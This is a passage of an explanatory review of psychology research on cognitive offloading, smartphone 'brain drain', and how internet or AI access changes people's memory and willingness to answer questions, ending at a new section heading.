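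Part of the loss may instead happen during the test. People who expect a list and then find that they can't have it may be surprised or start to worry, and either could make it harder to retrieve words that they did learn. Kelly and Risko cite an experiment in which people did worse on a short-term memory task after hearing an unexpected tone. This would be an effect of losing a tool rather than having one, so it wouldn't apply to a student whose chatbot stays available. In trials that remove an AI assistant without warning, surprise or worry could likewise account for part of any loss.

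Another result from the same laboratory fits the idea that how much people remember doesn't depend only on effort. Kelly and colleagues describe an experiment in which some people expected only partial help, the beginnings of the items they had to remember. They seemed to study about as hard as people who expected no help, but when they didn't get the help, they remembered clearly less. Either they had made less effort in some way that the measures missed, or something went wrong at the test.

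An experiment designed for another purpose provides some evidence that surprise is not the main cause. Lu, Kelly and Risko (2020), in *Offloading information to an external store increases false recall*, had students write down red words on one sheet and blue words on another. The students knew beforehand that they would have one of the sheets during the test and would have to remember the words on the other. On the fourth trial, they unexpectedly had neither sheet. They recalled 42 per cent of the words on the sheet they had expected to have and 78 per cent of the others. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 46 and 73 per cent.

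The same surprised students were tested on both lists, so surprise should have affected recall of both. But recall of the words they had always expected to need hardly changed between the third and fourth trials, going from 77 to 78 per cent in the first experiment and from 74 to 73 per cent in the repeat. This counts against a general failure of memory caused by surprise, though surprise might still do more damage to weakly learned words. The size of the gap in recall between the lists is also hard to interpret, because students could use the time they saved on one list to rehearse the other, and they tended to write down the words from the expected sheet last.

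### What people lose and what they keep

If people who expect a record mainly skip deliberate memorising, they should lose the kinds of memory that depend on it. A good test is memory for the first words in a list, which people usually remember better than words from the middle. The standard explanation is that people have had the most chances to repeat the first words.

In *Offloading memory*, Kelly and Risko (2019) ran two experiments, each with 64 students who listened to lists of twenty words. Both experiments had three trials with the list available and one without. In the first experiment, students who expected to have their list recalled the first word 42 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for those who knew they would not have it. In the second, the figures were 34 and 73 per cent. Expecting the list did not reduce recall of the last words. In an unplanned analysis combining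 both experiments, students who expected the list recalled more of the last two words (68 per cent against 54). A similar pattern appears when experimenters tell people to forget certain words, which also reduces recall of the early words but not the late ones.

Later work made the contrast look less sharp. Kelly and Risko (2019), in *The Isolation Effect When Offloading Memory*, tested 50 students, who each did one trial expecting to have the list and one not. Expecting it lowered recall of the first two words from 87 to 55 per cent, but it also lowered recall of the middle words from 60 to 34 per cent and of the last two from 53 to 37 per cent. Recall still fell most for the early words, but the drop was no longer significantly larger than for the middle words.

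That experiment was mainly about memory for a word that stands out. The tenth word in each list appeared in large red letters among smaller white ones. People tend to remember such an item even without special effort, so by the rule above, expecting to have the list should not reduce recall of it. The expectation lowered recall of the surrounding white words but had no significant effect on recall of the red one. Since each student saw only one red word per list, a modest loss could have gone unnoticed.

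People also seem to keep the general theme of what they read, which psychologists call gist. In *The gist of it*, Lu, Kelly and Risko (2022) compared lists built around a theme, such as *nurse*, *patient* and *medicine*, with lists of the same words shuffled to remove the theme. A theme normally helps recall, because remembering that the words were about hospitals brings some of them to mind. If people who expect a record don't take in the theme, they should lose that advantage.

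| Experiment | Expected the list, shuffled words | Expected the list, themed words | Did not expect it, shuffled words | Did not expect it, themed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 19% | 44% | 68% | 70% |
| 1b | 21% | 37% | 74% | 73% |
| 1c | 11% | 25% | 67% | 73% |
| 2a | 27% | 37% | 60% | 63% |
| 2b | 39% | 51% | 65% | 75% |

In each of these experiments, a theme helped people who expected the list at least as much as it helped the others. In the first three, it seemed to help them far more, but those experiments used the red and blue sheets, and a theme strangely gave almost no help with the words that people expected to have to remember. Students wrote those words down first, when they may still have had the exact words in mind and not needed a theme to find them. The last two experiments avoided this problem by using one list at a time, and the benefit of a theme did not differ significantly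 between people who expected the list and people who did not.

People who expected to have the list kept the gist but still remembered fewer words. In experiment 2b, they recalled half of the themed words, while people who didn't expect to have it recalled three quarters. The gist was also easy to get, because the theme of a list about hospitals is obvious at a glance. The argument of a difficult chapter is also a kind of gist, but a reader may have to work hard to understand it. In that case, the rule predicts that she would lose the argument along with the details.

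People who remember the theme of a list but lose the details can "remember" words that fit the theme but were never on the list. The red and blue lists in the 2020 experiments came from a test of this kind of false memory, in which people study words like *bed*, *rest* and *awake* and later often recall *sleep*, which was not included. On the last trial, 38 per cent of students recalled the missing word for the list they had expected to have, compared with 10 per cent for the list they had to memorise. In the repeat experiment, the figures were 35 and 13 per cent. However, false recall for the list they had to memorise had been falling from trial to trial, so practice might explain part of the gap.

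Lu and colleagues removed that possibility in a further experiment with 80 students and a single list per trial, and the gap shrank but did not disappear. Expecting to have the list raised false recall from 21 to 40 per cent and lowered recall of the real words from 71 to 48 per cent. The students were probably not just guessing more freely, because they produced more wrong words related to the theme (16 against 3) but about as many unrelated ones (12 against 11). Lu and colleagues suggest that an exact memory of the list helps people to reject a word that fits the theme but wasn't on it. Similarly, a student who expects to have a chapter available later could remember its general subject but also recall a few plausible facts that it does not contain.

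### Important things and people's own predictions

People who expect to have a record also seem to give less priority to memorising what matters most. *The effect of external store reliance on actual and predicted value-directed remembering* (Park, Kelly and colleagues, 2022) tested this by assigning points to words. Half of the 24 words on each list earned 12 points if recalled, and the other half earned 3. When students knew that they would have no list, they recalled more of the high-value words than the low-value ones, by 11 percentage points in one experiment and 14 in another. When they expected the list, the differences were −2 and 4 percentage points, neither of which was significant. A third experiment, with 90 people recruited online, also found a smaller advantage for high-value words when people expected the list. The evidence that expecting the list reduces this advantage is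 a little weaker than these results suggest, because in two of the three experiments the reduction fell just short of significance in an alternative analysis.

This follows from the rule. With the invented values of g and c used earlier, a 12-point word is worth the effort as long as the chance of having the record is below about 0.58, and a 3-point word is never worth it. But the rule multiplies V by 1 − s, which is zero when people are sure of the record, so a valuable word then gives them no more reason to study than a low-value one. Park and colleagues expect the difference to return if the information is important enough or the record unreliable enough. For example, someone might well memorise a wedding anniversary that is also in her calendar.

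People have some idea that this is happening to them. In the third experiment, people took two tests without a list, one after being warned from the start that they would not have it and one after expecting to have it. Just before each test, when they knew they would have no list, they predicted how many words they would recall. They predicted that they would do somewhat worse when they had expected the list, but the actual loss was 21 percentage points larger than the predicted loss. On average, their predictions were 16 points too high after expecting the list and 5 points too low after the warning. The correlation between predicted and actual recall was also weaker when they had expected the list (0.21) than when they had been warned (0.51).

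The predictions are also some evidence against the surprise explanation. Stopping to make them gave people a moment to get used to the bad news before the test started, and the loss was still large.

The loss is much smaller for recognition, and Kelly and colleagues found that people did not predict any. The loss that does occur affects words that people distinctly remember studying. This fits the same account, since that kind of memory is thought to need more attention than a vague sense that a word is familiar.

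A record need not lead to poor memory if people have a good enough reason to learn. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) had students copy patterns of pictures on a tablet, with 172 students in each of three experiments. The students could look back at the original as often as they liked, so the study tested the effects of consulting a record rather than just having one available. When looking back was slower, students relied on it less and remembered the patterns better afterwards. When students could choose how often to look back, knowing that a memory test was coming did not remove the memory loss from doing so. But when the researchers forced students to look back as much as possible, those who knew about the test almost made up for the loss. They may have used the effort they saved on copying to learn the patterns. The students in the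 Waterloo experiments who expected to have the list had no comparable reason to learn the words.

### When recording itself does the harm

Studies of photography raise doubts about whether people remember less because they expect to have a record. In *Point-and-shoot memories* (2014), the psychologist Linda Henkel asked people touring a museum to photograph some objects and only look at others. They later remembered fewer of the objects they had photographed, and fewer details about them. The loss disappeared when she asked people to zoom in on one part of an object, even though they still had a photograph.

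Julia Soares and Benjamin Storm tested the explanation more directly in *Forget in a Flash* (2018). In one experiment, people took pictures with Snapchat, an app whose photos vanish, and in another they deleted each photo themselves. They didn't expect to have the pictures to rely on later, but they still remembered less of what they had photographed. The loss was as large as when people expected to keep the photos. Taking a picture may interrupt looking, or may leave people feeling that they have already taken the scene in.

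These results are a reason to be cautious about studies that compare recording something with not recording it, including the comparison of screenshots with plain viewing. They matter much less for the Waterloo experiments, where everyone wrote or typed every word whether or not they expected to see the list again. Expecting a record does seem to lower memory for word lists, but a good part of what people call digital forgetting may come from the distraction of using the device.

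### Promising ChatGPT

Vzorin, Petrova and Sedykh tried the same method with ChatGPT in a small pilot at Moscow State University, which they presented in 2024 as *ChatGPT May Foster Human Gist Memory While Offloading Less Sufficient Information*. Students who were used to ChatGPT read three texts. Depending on the condition, they expected to have the text during the test, to be able to use ChatGPT, or to have neither. They then had to answer multiple-choice questions from memory about the exact wording, the details, the main points and the situation that the text described.

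The researchers expected that people who could leave the details to a tool would have more attention to spare for the meaning. The averages leaned that way, with students who expected ChatGPT doing best on the main points and the situation, and worst on details and wording. But the pilot had only 27 participants, and the differences between conditions did not vary significantly with the type of question (p = 0.131). Three conditions and four types of question give twelve averages, and some pattern among them would be likely to appear by chance. The paper also does not report whether students who expected ChatGPT remembered less overall, which would be the result closest to those of the word-list experiments.

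Vzorin and colleagues planned a larger study, but experiments that promise people an AI and then withhold it are still hard to find.

### From word lists to chatbots

The Waterloo results are unusually consistent. The researchers registered their plans in advance, repeated most of the experiments, and found a loss in recall every time. But nearly all of this work comes from one laboratory and covers a narrow situation. People learned lists of 15 to 30 words, and the test began less than half a minute after the last word. These experiments don't show how large the loss would be after a week, when people who had tried to remember the words would also have forgotten a good deal.

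The online experiments may also overstate the effect for people in general. To make sure that participants had followed the instructions, the researchers replaced anyone who recalled fewer than 80 per cent of the words while the list was on the screen. This excluded people who weren't paying attention, but also people who ignored the list and relied on their own memory, whose recall would have dropped least when the list disappeared.

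In another way, the experiments may understate the effect. Everyone had to write or type every word, so even the least motivated student paid attention to each one for a few seconds. A student reading a chapter with a chatbot available can skip a hard paragraph altogether.

The biggest difference is in what the record contains. A list holds exactly the words that will come up in the test, so a person who has it is unlikely to make a mistake. An AI assistant writes a new answer each time, which may be mistaken or may not match the chapter that the student was supposed to read. For her, s is the chance that the assistant will be available and will also give a good answer. If she has often caught it making mistakes, she has a reason to study that nobody in these experiments had. She also has to ask the assistant questions, which a list doesn't require, and if she has learned nothing about gene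 editing, she may not know what to ask.

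## Whether a device lying nearby drains attention

The people in the word-list experiments expected their record to help them with the test. According to the brain drain hypothesis, a phone might affect someone's thinking even when it is no help. A student who reads a chapter with her phone beside the book may have to make an effort not to look at it, which may leave her with less capacity for the chapter.

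Ward, Duke and colleagues (2017), in *Brain Drain*, gave the hypothesis its name and its best-known evidence. Some things catch people's attention automatically because they so often matter, such as their own name in a conversation they are ignoring. They argue that a person's own phone now has a similar pull, citing a finding that the sound of one's own phone, but not of someone else's, sets off the same involuntary reaction as one's name. When the phone is irrelevant to the task, people have to suppress that reaction, which takes up some of the limited capacity they also need for holding information in mind and solving new problems.

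So the hypothesis is not about distraction in the ordinary sense. A student who keeps wondering about her messages has let her attention wander. The brain drain hypothesis concerns the student who keeps her mind on the chapter and pays for it without noticing. If she has capacity C, the chapter needs D, and ignoring the phone takes s, her reading suffers only when

D + s > C

With invented values of 10 for C and 1 for s, 9 would remain, so performance would drop on a task that needs 10 but not on one that needs 6. The hypothesis therefore predicts a loss on demanding tasks but not on easy ones. It also predicts a larger loss when the phone is in view and when its owner depends on it more, since both should raise s.

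### The original experiments

In their first experiment, Ward and colleagues tested 520 students, who all silenced their phones. Some put the phone face down on the desk, some kept it in a pocket or bag, and some left it in another room. The students then took two tests. One measured working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) by having them remember a series of letters while doing sums. The other measured fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems) by having them choose the missing piece of a pattern.

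Students whose phones were in another room did better than those with phones on their desks. Students with phones in pockets or bags scored in between and did not differ significantly from either group. The effects were small. The phone's location accounted for about 1.5 per cent of the variation in scores on each test.

When asked how often they had thought about their phones, students in every group most commonly answered "not at all", and 76 per cent of all students thought the phone's location had not affected their performance. Ward and colleagues take this as a sign that a nearby phone drains attention without people noticing, but one would expect the same answers if the phone had no effect.

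The second experiment, with 275 students, kept the working memory test but replaced the patterns with a simple test of sustained attention, in which students responded quickly to some signals and ignored others. Half the students switched their phones off. Students whose phones were in another room scored 4.67 points higher on working memory than students whose phones were on the desk, which implies a d of about 0.4 if the groups were of equal size. The phone's location made no difference to sustained attention, as the hypothesis predicts for an undemanding task. Switching the phone off made no difference either, so secret checking or incoming messages can't explain the difference in working memory.

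Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their results fit another explanation equally well, in which people use up capacity monitoring the phone for signals instead of suppressing their interest in it. People have little reason to monitor a phone that is off, but they may do it out of habit. In one survey, 89 per cent of mobile phone users said they had at least occasionally felt their phone vibrate when it had not.

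A third possibility is that the instructions kept the phone on students' minds. The experimenters told students in the desk group to bring their phones "for use in a later study", while those in the other-room group left everything in the lobby as usual. The desk group therefore had a reason to think about their phones that people who just leave a phone on the table don't have.

The claim that dependent users suffer most also comes from the second experiment. Students rated statements such as "I would have trouble getting through a normal day without my cellphone". The phone's location had no significant effect on students who scored low on dependence, but it did affect those with average or high scores. How fond students were of their phones made no difference. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence for the main result, because the questionnaire was exploratory, the finding was only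 just significant (p = 0.04), and students answered the questions after the tests, when their phone's location could have influenced their answers.

### Attempts to find the effect again

Ruiz Pardo and Minda (2022), in *Reexamining the "brain drain" effect*, preregistered a repeat of the second experiment with the same tasks and conditions. The phone's location made no difference to working memory or sustained attention. FORRT's *Brain Drain*, an entry in the atlas of replications, lists two failed replications, but these seem to be earlier and later versions of this study.

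This failed replication only partly rules out the original effect. Its four estimates for memory range from −0.17 to 0.14 (negative numbers mean that people did worse with the phone nearby) and average close to zero. But each has a margin of error of about 0.35 in either direction, so a modest loss remains possible. In her doctoral thesis, *It's Not My Phone, It's Me* (2022), Ruiz Pardo concluded that there may be a small effect but not a consistent one.

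The result for dependence has not held up any better. In *Does a smartphone on the desk drain our brain?*, Hartmann, Martarelli and colleagues (2020) tested about 300 people on short-term memory and on remembering to do something later. They found no overall effect of having the phone on the desk. The people who did better without it were those least dependent on their phones, the reverse of the earlier pattern.

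If a phone's pull causes the loss, making people miss their phones should increase it. In *Smartphone and Cognitive Processes*, Pileggi, Manara and colleagues (2025) had people go without their phones for five hours and then take cognitive tests. During the tests, one group had their phones beside them, switched off, and the other had them in another room. The study again found no sign of brain drain. However, both groups had been deprived of their phones, and people may crave a phone they can't see as much as one they can. If so, craving could have taken up mental capacity in both groups and hidden a difference between them.

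Some people cite brain drain as a reason for banning phones in schools. *Does the mere presence of smartphones impact cognition in the high school classroom?* (Le Roux, Parry and Feldman, 2025) describes two experiments in ordinary classes in South Africa, using 20 pattern problems like those in the 2017 study. In the first, 195 boys had their phones either on their desks or in schoolbags next to them. In the second, 115 girls had theirs on their desks, in their bags, or in sealed envelopes on the teacher's desk.

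| Phone's location | Boys' average score (out of 20) | Girls' average score (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| On the pupil's desk | 12.95 | 12.87 |
| In a bag beside the desk | 12.38 | 11.81 |
| On the teacher's desk | not tested | 13.28 |

A visible phone did no clear harm in either school. If anything, pupils did worst with the phone in a bag, but the only reliable difference was between girls with phones in bags and girls with phones on the teacher's desk. A few very low scores pulled down the averages in the bag groups. Le Roux and colleagues suspect that those pupils gave up, perhaps because they were worried about their phones or wanted them back. But the girls reported similarly low anxiety wherever their phones were, so anxiety is not an obvious explanation.

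The odd result for bags may also reflect differences between classes. Le Roux and colleagues assigned whole classes to each location, with only three classes per location in the girls' school, and the school did not record which class each girl was in. One unmotivated class could have produced a gap of this size. Both experiments were also too small to rule out a slight effect. The boys' experiment compared two locations that both kept the phone within easy reach, so it tested the effect of seeing the phone more than the effect of having it nearby.

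### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Three research groups have combined the results of these and similar experiments and reached different conclusions. Böttger, Poschik and Zierer (2023), in *Does the Brain Drain Effect Really Exist?*, report that the effect exists. Parry (2024), in *Does the Mere Presence of a Smartphone Impact Cognitive Performance?*, covers 7,093 participants and finds a significant effect only on working memory. Hartanto, Lua and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Mere Presence of Smartphone on Cognitive Functions*, find no significant effect overall.

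In the table, the brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals, and negative numbers again mean worse performance with a phone present.

| | Effects combined | All tasks together | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Böttger and colleagues | 43 | −0.14 (−0.24 to −0.03) | −0.23 (−0.36 to −0.10) |
| Parry | 56 | Mainly separate analyses for each ability | −0.20 for working memory |
| Hartanto and colleagues | 166 | −0.02 (−0.06 to 0.01) | −0.13 (−0.25 to −0.02) for one working memory test |

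Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as presence. Böttger and colleagues report an overall effect of "smartphone use and presence", which covers more than a phone lying nearby. In one study they included, phone calls disturbed medical students during a practical exam, and the students' scores fell from 8.5 to 7.4 in one round and from 7.6 to 6.9 in another. These losses are large, but the study tested the effect of phone calls, not of a silent phone nearby. In another study, nursing students rated their own attentiveness, which doesn't measure performance. Hartanto and colleagues accepted only experiments that varied the mere presence of a phone and measured performance objectively.

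The overall figure of −0.14 is hard to interpret because it mixes the effects of using a phone with those of having one nearby, but this doesn't explain the result for memory. The study of phone calls was in a different category, and most of the memory studies compared having a phone present with having it absent. The average for memory, −0.23, is also close to Parry's −0.20 for working memory.

Another difference is the range of tasks. Hartanto and colleagues included tests of spelling, reading and simple reactions, on which the hypothesis predicts little or no loss. Only 22 of their 166 effects came from the test with letters and sums that Ward and colleagues had used. If a phone lowered scores on that test by 0.13 and had no effect on the others, and every effect counted equally, the overall average would be 22 × (−0.13) / 166, or about −0.02, which is what Hartanto and colleagues found.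 An overall average near zero is therefore compatible with a small loss of working memory. However, they found no significant difference between tasks that demand mental control and tasks that don't, although the demanding tasks tested much besides working memory.

Ward defends the hypothesis along similar lines. In Shayla Love's Scientific American podcast *Is Your Phone Actually Draining Your Brain?*, he said that the effect should appear in working memory, because ignoring the phone uses it up. This is a fair defense, since the 2017 paper predicted a loss of working memory but not of sustained attention. However, it also predicted a loss of fluid intelligence. Parry's estimate for that is similar in size (−0.18) but not significant, and it combines only seven effects.

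The estimated effect on working memory may be too large. Hartanto and colleagues found that, on the test with letters and sums, less precise studies tended to report larger losses, a common sign that small studies finding little or no effect were not published. When they corrected for this, the estimate shrank from −0.13 to −0.04 and was no longer significant. They also suspect that experimenters who knew where each phone was may have unintentionally influenced the results.

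Most of the individual studies were too small to settle the question. For effects of the size Parry found, the average study had only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of getting a significant result, and a study would get one 5 per cent of the time even if phones had no effect. Detecting a d of 0.2 four times out of five would take nearly 400 people in each of two groups, but the median sample in Hartanto's analysis had 91 people in total. A loss of working memory with a d of around 0.2 is possible, but so is one too small to matter, and a large general drain on thinking is very unlikely.

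Studies whose samples had higher average phone dependence did not find larger effects either. That comparison could miss a difference between individuals, because a sample with a moderate average can include both people who depend heavily on their phones and people who hardly use them.

### From phones to AI assistants

Phones should be a favourable case for the brain drain hypothesis because they bring messages, news and contact with friends. Ward and colleagues cite an estimate that owners interact with them 85 times a day. An AI assistant mostly responds only when asked. If a phone on the desk takes up little or no mental capacity, a chatbot in an unopened tab probably won't take up much either. Ward and colleagues allow, however, that other technologies could have the same effect if they became as central to people's lives.

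The comparison is imperfect because the phones were irrelevant to the tests. According to the theory behind the hypothesis, things attract more attention when they are relevant to a person's current goal. A student stuck on a hard paragraph about gene editing may feel little temptation to check her messages but a strong temptation to ask a chatbot that could explain it. Nobody in the phone experiments faced that temptation, and resisting it could itself be a burden, as some economic models assume.

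The null results also are not evidence against the effects on memory and effort. Students in Ward's experiments could not use their phones for the tests in any of the three locations, so moving a phone to another room removed an object that might distract them, but not a source of answers. In the word-list experiments, people remembered less because they expected to see the list again, not because it was nearby. A student who puts her phone in a drawer still has a reason to study less if she knows she can ask a chatbot later.

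The evidence of distraction is stronger for phones that interrupt. Hartanto and colleagues consider the distracting effect of notifications well documented, and they cite an experiment which found that notifications impaired performance even when people did not respond. An AI assistant that sends unprompted reminders or suggestions could distract people in the same way, though reading its messages counts as consulting it.

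## Deciding whether one knows enough to answer

The phones in the brain drain experiments could not help anyone with the tests, but a device that can supply the answer might affect whether people try to answer. Suppose a tutor asks a student which protein cuts the DNA in gene editing. The student thinks it is Cas9 but isn't certain. She can say "Cas9" or say that she doesn't know. Declining to answer when one could have guessed is called judgment suspension.

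In 1996, the psychologists Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith proposed that people judge how likely their answer is to be right and give it only if their confidence is above a threshold, which they raise when mistakes have worse consequences. Having an AI tool available could therefore change how often people say "I don't know" by changing their threshold or their confidence.

### Where the threshold should be

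Suppose that a right answer earns 10 cents, a wrong one costs 10 cents, and declining pays nothing. If p is the chance of being right, an answer is worth on average

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 cents

which is more than nothing when p is above 0.5. If a mistake cost 30 cents instead, the threshold would be 0.75. If mistakes cost nothing, any guess would be worth making.

The sum changes when people can look the answer up. Say that a right answer is worth R and a wrong one nothing, that the tool is right with probability q, and that using it costs k in time and trouble. Answering from memory is worth pR and looking it up is worth qR − k, so people should rely on memory only when

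p > q − k/R

With R = 10 and q = 0.95, the threshold is 0.65 for a web search that costs 3 and 0.85 for a chatbot that costs 1. Someone who is 75 per cent sure should answer from memory if she has only the search engine, but ask the chatbot if she has one. A better or cheaper tool raises the threshold. In practice, q is her own estimate of how often the tool is right, and that estimate may be badly wrong.

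A higher threshold leads to fewer but more reliable answers from memory. For example, someone might have chances of 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 of answering five questions correctly. With a threshold of 0.5, she answers all five and can expect to get 3.8 right, or 76 per cent. With a threshold of 0.85, she answers only two and can expect to get 1.8 right, or 90 per cent.

### Saying "don't know" when the internet is available

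Amanda Ferguson, David McLean and Evan Risko found this pattern in a 2015 study. They asked about 100 people general-knowledge questions, such as what the capital of France is, and people first had to say whether they knew the answer. Everyone had internet access for half of the study. Risko explains in *Access to the Internet influences our willingness to answer questions* that people who said they knew the answer then gave it, with or without access. Those who said they didn't know had to look it up if they had access, and otherwise went on to the next question.

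People were about 5 per cent more likely to say "don't know" when they had internet access, according to University of Waterloo's *Access to the Internet makes us less willing to say we know things*. They also gave fewer correct answers overall but were right more often when they did answer, according to the study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Internet Access Makes Us Less Willing to Rely on Knowledge*. Both results would follow if internet access made people require more confidence before answering.

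In some contexts, people with internet access also had a weaker feeling of knowing, which is the sense that one knows something even if one hasn't recalled it yet. This explained only part of the drop in their willingness to answer. Access may therefore have made people feel less knowledgeable and also want to be surer before answering.

The researchers suggest several reasons people might want to be surer. Being wrong may seem less excusable when the right answer is a few clicks away. People may also want to check an answer they half remember, or may enjoy finding out. In these cases "don't know" means something closer to "let me check", and the person may have a fairly good idea of the answer.

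The study separates availability from consultation unusually well, because people decided whether they knew each answer before they could look it up. The separation is not perfect, since by the later questions they had already looked up some earlier answers. They also could not leave a question unanswered when they had access, so the study can't show how often people would have chosen to look things up.

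Grdić (2020) tried to replicate this result in *Kako dostupnost Interneta utječe na procjene vlastitog znanja?*, a master's thesis at the University of Rijeka in Croatia, and found the reverse. Grdić tested 81 psychology students on 44 general-knowledge questions and 44 psychology questions. When they didn't know an answer, 44 of the students could use Google on their phones and the other 37 could not, so each student was tested under one condition rather than both. Those who could use Google said "I know" to 69 per cent of the questions, and the others to 59 per cent. The difference came mainly from the psychology questions (61 against 47 per cent). For general knowledge, the difference (76 against 71 per cent) was not significant.

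The rule for looking things up can partly explain this. Specialist questions are harder to search for, which lowers q and raises k. Students with phones had to do a search if they said "I don't know", while students without phones just moved on, so those with phones had a reason to claim that they knew. But people who answer more readily should make more mistakes, and the students with phones made fewer. They were right on 79 per cent of the questions they said they knew, compared with 74 per cent for the others. Perhaps they happened to know more, or perhaps some pressed "I know" and then checked their phones anyway. The 2015 study avoided the first problem by comparing people with themselves. Even so, the effect was about 5 per cent and reversed in a replication, so it is not firmly established.

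### Saying "don't know" less when AI gives advice

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports a much larger effect in the opposite direction. In five experiments with 3,132 people in total, the researchers asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. People could always decline to answer. Some could also press a button to get advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it nearly always got these questions wrong. If the advice had usually been right, following it would have been sensible, and a fall in "don't know" answers would have been hard to interpret.

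In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, compared with 6 per cent for people who could ask it. The model failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, so the second experiment used replies saved from the first. This time, people without AI declined 44 per cent of the questions, and people with it declined 3 per cent.

The next three experiments added payments for half the participants, who earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, as in the example above. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically next to every question.

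| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI | Requests for advice (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% | 5.44 |
| 2, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% | 4.93 |
| 3, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% | 5.27 |
| 3, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% | 4.53 |
| 4, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% | shown unasked |
| 4, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% | shown unasked |

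People with AI tried more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. Without money at stake, they did about as well as someone who copied every reply. Two of the eighteen saved replies contained an answer that the researchers accepted as correct (a green turtle and a white football kit). The AI had described the kit as white with blue trim, so copying would have scored between 6 and 11 per cent, depending on how strictly the researchers marked that answer.

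When people had AI, money made them ask for less advice and made them roughly one and a half to two times as likely to be right. In experiment 4 they could not avoid the advice, so the gain there must have come from rejecting it more often. Money had a smaller effect on how often people declined to answer. That effect was not significant in experiment 2, but in experiment 3, where every question came with a reminder of the payments, money made people decline more often both with and without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken this effect, but they found no significant sign of that in any of the three experiments.

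How often people declined without AI also depended on the procedure. The low rates in experiment 2 may be due to asking people how confident they were after each answer, which could have encouraged them to guess. The researchers also counted blanks and random typing as declining. Some people may have left a question blank to save effort rather than because they thought it wrong to guess, and AI advice would have given them something to type.

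### Threshold or confidence?

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer from AI lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to answer. Their confidence data, collected only in experiment 2, allow a simpler explanation, which is that AI makes people more confident and their threshold stays the same. On a scale from 0 to 100, average confidence was 30 without AI and 76 with it when no money was at stake, and 38 and 74 when money was at stake. Part of the gap arises because more people declined to answer without AI, and people who decline presumably report low confidence. But even if everyone who declined had reported zero, average confidence among those who answered without AI and with no money at stake would have been only about 36.

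If people treat the scale as a percentage chance of being right, a confidence of 74 is well above the threshold of 50 that the payments imply, so answering would seem to earn almost 5 cents per question. But the people with AI in that condition lost more than 6 cents per question on average. They could have been following the same rule as everyone else while greatly overestimating the chance that the AI was right. To show that the threshold had moved, a study would have to compare people who were equally confident and find that those with AI were more willing to answer.

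If the trouble is misplaced trust, better information about when an assistant is likely to be wrong might help. Marcoccia and colleagues gave participants no feedback from which to learn this, and trusting the AI was not obviously foolish. When the researchers put the same questions to three leading commercial models, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. The researchers acknowledge that the effect might differ when the advice is usually correct. They also acknowledge that their data can't separate trust from other explanations, such as a feeling that committing to an answer is less of a burden when one is available.

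People without AI were also imperfect judges. In experiment 3, those playing for money answered about 59 per cent of the questions and got about 45 per cent of those right, so on average they would have done slightly better by declining every question. Participants lost about 36 cents over the six questions with AI, compared with about 3 cents without it.

### What "merely having access" means

Most participants read the AI's advice before they decided, so the fall in "don't know" answers may not be an effect of availability alone, although the paper's abstract attributes it to "merely having access to AI". Without money at stake, people in experiment 2 asked for the advice on an average of 5.44 of the six questions, or 91 per cent, so nearly all of them count as askers in the formula for the access effect.

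By a rough calculation, the unread advice explains at most a small part of the fall in declining. Suppose that people would have declined the remaining 9 per cent of questions at the same rate as people without AI, 17 per cent, and that having AI available reduced this to zero. That would account for only about 1.6 of the 16 percentage points of the fall. The same calculation for experiment 3 without money gives about 4 points out of 30.

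Marcoccia and colleagues do not separately analyse the people who did not request advice or the questions on which they did not request it, but their averages set upper limits on how often people declined to answer those questions. If every "don't know" in the AI groups came from a question on which the person had not asked for advice, people declined 15 per cent of those questions in experiment 2 without money, compared with 17 per cent for people without AI. The gap is larger in the other conditions. In experiment 3 without money, for example, the limit is 14 per cent, compared with 32 per cent without AI. People are less likely to ask when they think they already know the answer, so these gaps should not be read as an effect of the unused tool.

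Experiment 4 supports the same conclusion. It removed the choice of whether to ask the AI, and the rate at which people declined to answer fell by about as much as in experiment 3. Showing people an answer is therefore enough to make them decline less often. The experiments are strong evidence that people seldom say "I don't know" once an AI has given them an answer, but they provide very little evidence about people who have an AI available and don't consult it.

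The groups without AI may also have had some help. Participants took the study online, so people in any group could have searched for the film. The researchers did not record whether people who rejected the AI's advice had consulted other sources.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The internet study and the film study differ mainly in what happened after someone said "I don't know". In the internet study, it led to a search. In the film study, people could ask the AI first, and "I don't know" ended the question. The student who is unsure about Cas9 could seem less willing to answer by the first study's measure when she tells her tutor that she would like to check. Within a minute, after asking the chatbot, she could repeat its answer with confidence and seem more willing by the second study's measure.

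Grdić reports that before searching, students with phones said "I don't know" to 24 per cent of the general-knowledge questions, not much less than the 29 per cent for students without phones. After searching, they left under 5 per cent of these questions unanswered, compared with 26 per cent for students without phones. For the psychology questions, students with phones left 15 per cent unanswered after searching, and students without phones left 53 per cent. People who have read an answer have less reason to decline a question, regardless of how having a phone available affects their willingness to answer from memory.

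In the formulas too, the tool raises the confidence threshold for answering before a search, because it gives people an alternative to answering. After a search, they have a new answer whose chance of being right depends on the tool, and if they trust the tool, their confidence will easily pass the threshold.

A cleaner test with AI would ask people to answer or decline each question before they could open the assistant, and tell only a randomly chosen half that they could use it afterwards. The 2015 study used a similar design, but it tested web searches and found a small effect. A chatbot that people believe to be accurate and find quicker than searching should make them require even more confidence before answering, though the film study can't show whether it does.

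### Following wrong answers to puzzles

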